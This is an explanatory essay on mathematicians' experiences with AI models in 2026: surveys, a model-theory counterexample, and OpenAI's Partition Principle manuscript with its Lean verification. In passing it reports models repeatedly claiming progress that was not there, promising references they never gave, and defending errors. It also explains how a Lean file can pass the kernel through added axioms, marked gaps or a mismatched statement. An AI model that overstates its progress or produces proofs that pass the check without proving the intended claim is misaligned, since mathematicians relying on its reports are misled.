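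In *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, written in August after OpenAI had announced solutions to ten major open problems, Gowers (2026) tries to explain the pattern of the models' successes. He observes that nearly all the most famous ones are examples or counterexamples. He doubts that models are especially good at existence statements, because almost every proof involves finding something, such as a stronger statement that makes an induction work. He suggests instead that the successes come from two clear advantages, wide knowledge and speed, which let a model try a great many fairly ordinary ideas until one works.

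People have to be more selective. If a proof takes ten steps, with ten plausible choices at each, there are ten billion routes, too many to explore one by one. A mathematician who can rule out eight of the ten choices every time has only 1,024 left. Gowers calls this ability a "nose" for progress, and his impression was that ChatGPT 5.6 Pro didn't quite have it yet. It suggested approaches that looked promising until he thought about them carefully. It also repeatedly announced that it had reduced his question to a narrower one, and he stopped finding this exciting after the fifth time without progress. He thought the model's nose might improve within a year or two. He would be convinced that it had by a proof that surprised him as much as the 2016 solution of the cap-set problem, which used a method unlike anything he had considered trying.

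His account is tentative, and he doesn't claim to have tested it. He thinks models are suited to several ways of finding examples, including building an object bit by bit so that it satisfies one condition after another. Set theorists build new universes of sets in much this way, so his account doesn't suggest that set theory is out of reach. Set theorists are more likely to be at a disadvantage because code helps them less. Pixton uses programs to calculate messy examples, but many of the objects Hamkins studies are infinite, and no program can list all their members.

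### Use in the autumn of 2026

Individual accounts can't show what is typical. For *Early career researcher responses to AI in math* (2026), Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff surveyed 268 graduate students and postdocs from nearly 60 institutions between 17 September and 8 October. The survey spread through mailing lists and word of mouth, so people with strong feelings about AI may have been more likely to answer. They describe it as an informal temperature check.

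According to Radar Digital's *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career* (2026), 85% of respondents who listed the tasks they use AI for included searching the literature, 68% finding errors, 54% proving specific results and 13% producing complete proofs. The other 15% of respondents skipped the question, and most of them use AI very little. If none of them used it for proofs, about 46% of all respondents used it to prove specific results. These figures don't measure how often AI succeeds at each task, but the order of the tasks is much the same as in Pixton's ranking.

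Of the users who rated their experience, 54.8% said they didn't like using AI in their research. Among respondents with a subscription, 62% paid for it at least partly themselves.

Published acknowledgements also suggest that mathematicians' use of AI rose quickly during 2026. *In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use* (Abrishami, 2026) reports that the share rose from 4% in April to 25% in August, when 6% of preprints credited AI with a substantial contribution to the research. Part of the rise may be because authors became more willing to admit using AI.

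De Bie (2026), in *On AI statements in mathematics papers*, read every paper posted in classical analysis and representation theory during one week in September. Of the 152 papers, 53 (34.9%) reported using AI for the mathematics, 8 reported only other uses such as language editing, 6 reported using no AI, and 85 had no statement. If all the statements were accurate, the true share of papers with AI-assisted mathematics could be anywhere from 35% to 91%.

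Later dates and better models probably explain much of the disagreement with Hamkins, but not all of it. One survey respondent gave a model a small lemma from a current project. The model correctly said the lemma was true and described it as well known, but it failed to produce the references it had promised and gave a faulty proof. The respondent called the exercise "a complete and utter waste of time and money." Another found AI probably at least as helpful as an advisor. Brandenberger and colleagues don't match these comments to particular models, so one respondent may have had a much better model than the other. *AI co-mathematician* (2026) avoids this problem because it describes a single tool, which Google DeepMind gave to a small number of professional mathematicians. Some made new discoveries with it, while others found it less effective for their work.

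Before Hamkins's interview, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson also reported a different experience. In September 2025, he told GPT-5 how he knew its answer was wrong (quoted in Willison 2025). The model apologised and tried again, and after a few rounds it helped him get unstuck on a problem about quantum computing. This is almost the reverse of claim 3, that models defend an error after someone points it out. Aaronson's problem was precise, technical and in his own specialism, so he could recognise both the wrong answers and the useful one.

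### Several critics for every argument

Fridman had suggested that people get better at using the models with practice. Najib Idrissi (2026) of Université Paris Cité describes his method in *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*. When a model gives him a promising argument, he asks two or three other models what is wrong with it, then reads it critically himself. The other models' objections often save him time, but he doesn't treat their agreement as confirmation, because the models' errors are not independent.

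An example with invented figures shows how much this matters. Suppose one argument in five is correct. Two critics each catch half of the wrong arguments and wrongly reject a tenth of the correct ones, and the user reads only the arguments that both accept. If the critics err independently, about 45% of the arguments he reads will be correct. If they always make the same mistakes, the second critic adds nothing and the figure is about 31%. Both figures are higher than the original 20%, but most of the arguments he reads will still be wrong.

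Idrissi worries most about unstated extra assumptions and theorems applied where they don't hold. Finding one such fault in pages of sensible mathematics takes expertise. He therefore reads an argument from an AI more suspiciously than one from a colleague whose work he knows. He considers his practice close to the advice of Pavel Etingof at MIT, who tells beginning mathematicians to keep up with the mathematics in anything they discuss with AI (Etingof 2026).

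The method would probably have spared Hamkins some garbage answers and some of the arguments about them, but it would not have given him correct answers if the models couldn't produce any. Skill with the models doesn't explain the other cases very well either. Gowers got a thesis chapter with ordinary prompts, while Pixton, after years of practice, still got little from the models' proofs. Wording can matter, since Barreto and Price got more attempts out of GPT-5.2 by making Erdős problems sound easier. But practised users mostly describe losing less time to wrong answers. Pixton thinks the first paragraph or so of a model's attempt is worth reading in case it offers a new perspective, and often stops there.

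### What people count as help

Hugo Duminil-Copin, a Fields medallist at Geneva, writes in *Care for a little more AI?* (2026) that the models are far better than he is at many mathematical tasks. He cites their encyclopedic knowledge of his field, whereas he sometimes struggles to remember his own proofs. But he also asks whether mathematics really needs a rapid spread of AI-generated proofs.

Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* draws on conversations with more than 20 mathematicians in Philadelphia that summer, and a fair number had found AI helpful in limited ways. Hamkins might have answered no even if AI had helped him in the same limited ways, because Fridman had asked him about a potentially great collaborator.

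People also want different things from mathematics. Idrissi most values creating concepts and explaining why something is true, and he doubts that a hundred times more theorems would make his mathematical life a hundred times better. If an AI settled a question in his field that had bothered him for years, he would be interested, but not satisfied until he understood why the answer was true. Hamkins, who likes simple arguments, might well feel the same.

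Some of the younger mathematicians who answered Brandenberger and colleagues had got correct proofs from AI and were unsure what to make of them. One had written papers around proofs that AI had found, and thought the papers were good for a CV but was not proud of them. Another was unsure whether some ideas had come from the AI or had occurred to the respondent during the conversation, the same uncertainty that lies behind claim 5. A third had spent two weeks proving a technical lemma, but the proof was wrong and an AI immediately found a much shorter one. The respondent was upset, and decided to leave such proofs to AI and work on the more conceptual parts.

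## Two open questions in logic answered with AI

Gowers and Pixton work far from Hamkins's field, so their experience with AI may not apply to it. But between late August and early October 2026, AI models answered two well-known questions in logic. James Freitag and Scott Mutchnik, model theorists at the University of Illinois Chicago, used an ordinary ChatGPT account to refute a conjecture from 1996 and wrote up the result themselves. Then an internal OpenAI model settled a question about the Axiom of Choice that was more than a century old. OpenAI published that result as a machine-written manuscript with a very long Lean proof. Asaf Karagila, an expert on the question, declined to read either.

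### Order and dependence

Model theory is the branch of logic that studies mathematical structures through the sentences that are true of them. A structure might be the whole numbers with addition, or a network of points and lines. A structure's theory is the set of all sentences true of it in a fixed formal language. Model theorists classify theories by the patterns their formulas can define.

One such pattern is an infinite ordering. A formula φ(x, y) has the order property if there are objects a₁, a₂, a₃, … and b₁, b₂, b₃, … such that φ(aₘ, bₙ) is true exactly when m is greater than n. For example, "x is greater than y" has this property in the whole numbers. A theory is stable if none of its formulas has the order property. Stable theories are unusually well behaved. One example is the theory of an infinite-dimensional vector space over the complex numbers.

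Simple theories form a wider class than stable ones. The usual example of a simple theory that isn't stable is the theory of the random graph, an infinite network that contains a copy of every network whose points can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. It therefore contains points a₁, a₂, … and b₁, b₂, … such that a line joins aₘ to bₙ exactly when m is greater than n, so "a line joins x to y" has the order property.

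Stable and simple theories share a notion called forking independence, which generalises linear independence in vector spaces. In three-dimensional space, two different lines through the origin are independent because they meet only at the origin. Two planes through the origin always share a line, so they depend on each other.

Hart, Kim and Pillay conjectured in 1996 that stable formulas, which are those without the order property, account for all dependence in simple theories. Whenever a depends on b, some stable formula should be true of a and b and be enough by itself to make a depend on b. Simple theories can contain orderings, but if the conjecture were true, explaining why one thing depends on another would never require one. Model theorists had proved this stable forking conjecture for several special kinds of theory. Freitag and Mutchnik showed that it is false in general in *A counterexample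 to the stable forking conjecture*, dated 31 August 2026.

### Multiplication that depends on a graph

Their counterexample uses a random graph with a left side and a right side, with lines only between points on opposite sides. Each point i has a symbol Xᵢ. These symbols follow the usual rules for adding, multiplying and dividing numbers, except that the order of multiplication sometimes matters. If i is on the left and j on the right, XᵢXⱼ equals XⱼXᵢ when a line joins i and j, and −XⱼXᵢ otherwise. The structure is an infinite-dimensional vector space whose scalars (the quantities that multiply vectors) are expressions in these symbols.

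A short calculation shows how the graph affects dependence between vectors.

1. Take four independent vectors e₁, e₂, e₃ and e₄.
2. For each point i on the left, let Aᵢ be the space of all combinations of e₁ + Xᵢe₂ and e₃ + Xᵢe₄.
3. For each point j on the right, let Bⱼ be the space of all combinations of e₁ + Xⱼe₃ and e₂ + Xⱼe₄.
4. Aᵢ contains (e₁ + Xᵢe₂) + Xⱼ(e₃ + Xᵢe₄), which is e₁ + Xᵢe₂ + Xⱼe₃ + XⱼXᵢe₄.
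5. Bⱼ contains (e₁ + Xⱼe₃) + Xᵢ(e₂ + Xⱼe₄), which is e₁ + Xᵢe₂ + Xⱼe₃ + XᵢXⱼe₄.
6. If a line joins i and j, these are the same vector, so the two spaces overlap. If no line joins them, the last terms have opposite signs, and comparing coefficients shows that the spaces have only the zero vector in common.

Aᵢ and Bⱼ therefore depend on each other exactly when a line joins i and j. The random graph contains the infinite ordering described above, so dependence can order an infinite sequence. That couldn't happen if a stable formula accounted for every dependence.

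Freitag and Mutchnik also had to prove that the theory is simple, because the conjecture concerns only simple theories. Whether it is simple depends on the choice of formal language. If the language has a separate operation for multiplying by each scalar, the theory is stable and so can't refute the conjecture. If formulas can refer to the whole system of scalars, the theory isn't simple. Freitag and Mutchnik use a language between these two, in which formulas can refer to the symbols Xᵢ but not to the whole system of expressions built from them.

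### What ChatGPT supplied

Freitag and Mutchnik call the counterexample "an AI-generated result". They based their arguments on proofs that GPT-5.6 Sol generated through Freitag's ChatGPT account. But they had prompted the model in detail, listing restrictions that a counterexample would have to satisfy and others that it probably would. They asked for a proof by a standard strategy that relies on a theorem of Kim and Pillay: if a notion of independence meets certain conditions, then the theory is simple and that notion is forking independence. They also wanted a structure of infinite rank (rank is a measure of complexity, somewhat like dimension), because Mutchnik's recent work had left little room for counterexamples of finite rank.

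By Gowers's measure, these prompts were hints, and only specialists could have given them, so the case gives some support to claim 5, that the ideas behind such successes come from the mathematicians. The origin of the in-between language is less clear. Freitag and Mutchnik call it perhaps the key general idea and trace it, in their own case, to a doctoral thesis by Kasal on a related kind of structure. They also say that they wrote some aspects of the specific setup themselves. They still think it unlikely that anyone would have found the counterexample soon without AI, and they are better placed than most to judge because they have worked on related conjectures for years.

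They wrote the paper themselves and used AI only to proofread the text. To write it, they had to work through every argument the model had supplied, so two specialists had checked the proof before anyone else saw it. Their statement on the use of AI doesn't include how many attempts failed, so we can't tell from this case how often the model was wrong (claim 2). The case does count against any general version of claim 1, because a chat model helped two logicians answer a question that mattered to them, eight months after Hamkins's interview came out.

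### More classes than pupils

The other question concerns the Partition Principle. Suppose a school divides 12 pupils into four classes, with no class empty. There can't be more classes than pupils, so each class can be assigned a different pupil. The Partition Principle is the claim that this also works for infinite sets. If a function f from a set B to a set A takes every member of A as a value, then there is a function g from A to B that never takes the same value twice. In the example, B is the set of pupils, A is the set of classes, and f sends each pupil to their class.

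The Axiom of Choice implies the principle:

1. For each member a of A, collect all the members of B that f sends to a. This collection is not empty, because f covers A.
2. Use the Axiom of Choice to pick one member from each collection, and call it g(a).
3. If a and a′ are different, f sends g(a) to a and g(a′) to a′, so g(a) and g(a′) are also different.

The principle can fail in ZF, the standard axioms without Choice. ZF allows a universe in which every set of points on a line has a well-defined length, and in such a universe one can divide the line into more pieces than it has points.

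The converse is much harder. The function g built from the Axiom of Choice gives each class one of its own pupils, but the Partition Principle only guarantees that different classes get different pupils. The first class might get a pupil from the second, and the second a pupil from the first. Someone can easily rearrange the pupils in a finite school, but for infinite sets there may be no rule for doing so, and then the principle doesn't lead to a choice of one member from each piece.

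Karagila recounts in *On the Partition Principle* that Felix Bernstein used the principle in 1901 and that Beppo Levi stated it explicitly the next year to point out a problem with Bernstein's proof. Ernst Zermelo gave it as one of his reasons for adopting the Axiom of Choice, which implies it. Bertrand Russell thought the two were equivalent but gave no proof. Karagila called the question of whether they are equivalent the oldest open problem in set theory.

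One reason for the difficulty is that the principle already implies many cases of Choice. David Pincus proved in 1978 that it allows choices from any collection that can be listed in order, even if the list continues past all the whole numbers. One of the simplest universes in which Choice fails has a numbered list of sock pairs but no way to choose one sock from every pair. By Pincus's theorem, the Partition Principle fails there too. To show that the principle doesn't imply Choice, someone had to find a universe in which choices from all listed collections are possible, some other choice is impossible, and the principle still holds for every pair of sets.

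### OpenAI's answer

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an internal model, grouped by problem into 372 families of results. Fortnow (2026), *OpenAI Math Collection*, catalogues part of the release and lists family 244 as "The Partition Principle does not imply Choice". The principle is strictly weaker than the axiom of choice, so Russell was wrong.

People had announced the same result before. In 2020 Karagila spent two weeks reading a paper that derived it from a new theory called Flow. Gilson (2026) announced another proof on 5 January in *Iterating PP-packages without Choice*, and later that month withdrew an earlier paper, *Partition Principle without Choice via Symmetric Iterations and Sheaf-Toposes* (2025). Most set theorists apparently still considered the question open in October, because at least two people then asked Karagila whether he would send OpenAI's chief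 executive, Sam Altman, the bottle of whisky he had promised for a solution.

OpenAI's manuscript draws on symmetric extensions, a standard method for building universes in which Choice fails. A set theorist adds new objects to a universe that satisfies Choice, then keeps only the sets that stay the same under most ways of rearranging those objects. If the new objects behave like pairs of socks, a rule that picks one sock from each pair changes when the socks in a pair are swapped, so the final universe doesn't contain the rule, and Choice fails there. The harder part is to show that whenever the final universe has a function from one set onto another, it also has a function from the second set to the first that never repeats a value.

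Karagila couldn't see how the manuscript did this. He wrote in *OpenAI, the Partition Principle, and mathematics* (Karagila 2026), posted on 8 October, that he can usually get a good idea of the strategy of a paper on the Axiom of Choice by skimming it, but that this was impossible here. His objections raise the separate questions of whether the model has proved a theorem, whether that theorem is the one people had asked about, and whether anyone will learn anything from the proof.

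### Bad writing and a correct proof

Karagila found the manuscript unclear and strangely organised, with terminology that was "a bit off". It proved some things he wouldn't expect such a paper to prove, and stated them oddly. He thought a journal should reject it without sending it to referees. He compared it to a paper in Swedish submitted to an American journal, since authors have to write so that their readers can follow.

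This is a fair standard for a journal, but it doesn't count against the theorem. A paper in Swedish can contain a correct proof, and a translator can make it available to everyone else. Karagila looked only briefly at the manuscript and didn't report a mistake in it. Hamkins's homework at Caltech had looked like a textbook despite being full of errors. This manuscript was badly written, but its proof passed a check in Lean, which doesn't depend on the quality of the prose.

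Karagila also objected to the references. The manuscript cites one of his papers as a basic introduction to symmetric extensions, which isn't the source he would have chosen. It relies on at least three sets of unpublished lecture notes, including his own, and cites his for a result that he is certain appears in published papers. Without a formal proof, relying on lecture notes would be a reason for doubt, because they may contain errors that no referee has caught. A complete Lean proof removes this doubt because it must prove every result it uses or take it from a library that Lean has already checked. Better references would still help readers and credit the right people.

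### What Lean checked

Karagila didn't read the Lean proof either. He said that he knew very little about using Lean and that the code was enormous. Some readers thought this was enough reason to disregard his other objections. Karagila replied on 10 October in a post called *Why I don't trust Lean code from AI*.

His critics were right about one thing. Someone who hasn't examined the Lean proof isn't in a position to reject the theorem because the prose is bad. But he doesn't need to understand Lean to object that the prose is bad, and some caution about AI-written Lean code is reasonable. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, an article about an earlier OpenAI release, lists three things that Lean's kernel, the small program that checks proofs, doesn't settle:

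- A file can add axioms of its own, and so assume what it should prove.
- A file can contain shortcuts. One command marks a gap as if it were a finished proof, and another hands part of the checking to a larger program that people then also have to trust.
- The formal statement may differ from the conjecture in the title.

Lean has a command that lists every axiom a theorem depends on. The list shows any added axioms, and also any gap that someone has marked as finished. A person with basic knowledge of Lean can check for both in minutes, however long the proof is, without reading the enormous part of the code.

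The remaining problem is harder, because Lean can't compare a formal statement with what people had in mind. *Asking the Right Question* (2026), a Stanford essay on supervising AI through formal methods, identifies this comparison as the part of the work that people still have to do. It is sometimes easy. Kevin Buzzard took less than five minutes to check both the statement and the proof of an answer to Grothendieck's question. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), the formal statement of one major result on prime numbers in the October release takes only nine lines and uses a definition already in Lean's library.

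The Partition Principle is more awkward, because Lean's main library includes a form of the Axiom of Choice among its axioms. Choice therefore holds for Lean's own collections, so the theorem can't be stated simply as the principle holding for them while Choice fails. A faithful statement has to treat ZF as a mathematical object. It needs a list of ZF's axioms, a definition of what it means to satisfy them or to prove something from them, and exact versions of the Partition Principle and Choice as sentences about sets. The theorem is then that ZF and the principle together don't prove Choice, provided that ZF is consistent.

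An error in any of these definitions could produce a true statement that is much easier to prove, and Lean would accept a correct proof of it. If the list left out one of ZF's axioms, for example, the theorem would concern a weaker system, and it is easier to show that a weaker system can't prove something. If the formal version of the principle covered only sets that can be listed in order, it would hold in every universe of sets, and Paul Cohen's work from the 1960s would already show that it doesn't imply Choice.

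On 10 October, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that the release's formal statements matched the original problems. Checking this is much less work than reading the proofs. For the Partition Principle, it requires someone who knows set theory and can read Lean definitions, or two people who have one skill each and work together. A set theorist who distrusts AI-written code could help without trusting any of the code that carries out the proof.

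### What set theorists learn from it

Karagila's most serious objection concerned time. He was finishing several papers and supervising doctoral students, and he saw no reason to work through a badly written manuscript when OpenAI hadn't asked experts to help improve it. He compared the release to a "Denial of Service", an attack that overwhelms a computer with requests. He had shown he was willing to read strange papers about this problem by spending two weeks on the Flow paper in 2020. At that rate, one reader would need nearly 28 years to get through all 722 manuscripts.

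OpenAI partly conceded this point. When it announced the release in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, it promised better citations and exposition and said it would pay for workshops on understanding major results produced by AI. Three weeks later, it announced three more results in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* and described its manuscripts as "raw research data". This time it had asked outside experts to organise groups to study the results. Karagila had suggested something similar, writing that the company could have found the time to ask a few mathematicians for advice.

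Karagila thus had a good case against the way OpenAI presented the proof. But even without a readable proof, set theorists no longer need to spend years trying to derive Choice from the Partition Principle, and anyone who uses the principle now knows that it is a weaker assumption. The answer alone doesn't show why it is weaker, or whether the method would work on related questions. One of these is whether the principle follows from an apparently weaker one, which states that if each of two sets covers the other, they are the same size.

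The counterexample to the stable forking conjecture was easier to learn from than the Partition Principle proof. Freitag and Mutchnik explain which familiar example they started from, what they changed and why the change matters, so other model theorists can reuse the idea. They could explain this because they had worked through the model's proofs themselves. The Partition Principle proof had a stronger guarantee of correctness, but by mid-October nobody had explained it to other set theorists in a similar way.

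On 14 November, Karagila reported that most of the people he had talked to, in set theory and outside it, were in no rush to read the October papers. He said people were annoyed and were debating whether they needed to decipher the papers at all, and that set theory had been "relatively unscathed" by the release. Fortnow's catalogue lists nine families under logic and computability, and the Partition Principle is the only one that clearly belongs to set theory. Other parts of logic were more affected. One family concerns the version of Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions. It concludes that no procedure can decide, for every equation built from whole numbers, unknowns, additions and multiplications, whether it has a solution in fractions. This problem is closely related to the halting problem, on which Hamkins has worked.

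### The October release in figures

The table gives the position on 10 October, mostly as Leech and colleagues report it. The numbers of families are calculated from their percentages.

| | Number |
|---|---|
| Problems given to the model | about 4,000 |
| Families of results published | 372 |
| Families that OpenAI counts as full solutions | about 234 (63%) |
| Families that solve special cases | about 100 (27%) |
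| Families with a complete Lean proof | about 156 (42%) |
| Manuscripts published | 722 |
| Manuscripts withdrawn | 3 |
| Manuscripts revised | 14 |

Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) attributes all three withdrawals to one sign error, which invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction on which the other two depended. A Chinese news report, 金融界's *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026), adds that only some of the 14 revisions repaired proofs, while others corrected statements, clarified assumptions or updated a citation.

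Few people had read the 722 manuscripts closely by then, so the three withdrawals are not a reliable measure of the error rate. OpenAI warned, in a notice that Fortnow quotes, that "some of the unformalized results could have issues." An error in one manuscript can also affect others that rely on it. The 62-page paper on Hilbert's tenth problem relies on two other results from the same release, which nobody had confirmed by 10 October.

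Still, claim 2, that the models' arguments are typically wrong, is a poor description of what OpenAI published. About 156 families have a complete Lean proof, and about 216 do not. Even if half of those 216 were wrong, about 71% of the whole release would be correct. Most of the release would be wrong only if more than 86% of the 216 were wrong. This assumes that the formal statements are the right ones.

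The comparison with Hamkins's experience is less direct, because he saw every answer his models gave him, whereas OpenAI published a selection. The model produced publishable results on about 9% of the problems, but that figure doesn't show how often it gave a wrong proof for the others and how often it gave up. The problems were also extremely hard. At that rate, a mathematician with ten equally hard questions would have about a 38% chance of getting no publishable result. The amount of computing was moderate, however. OpenAI estimated an average of roughly three hours of ChatGPT Pro's working time per result, and Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, reports that most results came from one prompt to a single AI agent.

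Outsiders can't confirm most of this. OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of the results, along with summaries of the model's reasoning. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) describes researchers' objections to OpenAI keeping the model to itself. A group called the Human Mathematics Association urged mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI, saying that they hadn't asked for this work and that the release was a display of power. Terence Tao reposted the statement.

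The release supports claim 6, Hamkins's exception for models tied to Lean. A complete Lean proof would have exposed the sign error before publication. Anyone who has checked the formal statement can also rely on a formalised result without trusting OpenAI, the model or the prose. That is a large change from 2025, when Hamkins had to find the bad step himself and then argue about it. But Lean doesn't make a proof easier to understand, and Hamkins prefers simple arguments.

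### From Navier–Stokes to the Riemann hypothesis

The largest AI results of these months lay outside logic, and the public couldn't use the models behind most of them when OpenAI announced them. Willison (2026), in *1st August 2026*, describes ten results from an internal version of Astra on problems that had seen no progress for at least a decade. In September, a stronger internal model proved that under the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, a smooth flow can develop an infinite value in finite time. According to The Next Web, this took about 10,000 AI agents 88 hours. OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* reports that by 21 September the same model had solved more than 100 other long-standing problems. The model also produced the October release, whose most striking result concerned the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis is about the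 zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. Apart from some well-understood exceptions, these zeros are complex numbers with real parts between 0 and 1, and the hypothesis is that every real part is exactly 1/2. The model proved that none is above 7/8, whereas earlier mathematicians had excluded only a narrowing region near 1. On 26 October OpenAI announced results on the Kakeya conjecture in geometry and on the existence of quantum chromodynamics, the physical theory of the force that binds quarks. It also announced a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard assumption about how long certain problems must take a computer. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis itself, found with AI, followed in November 2026.
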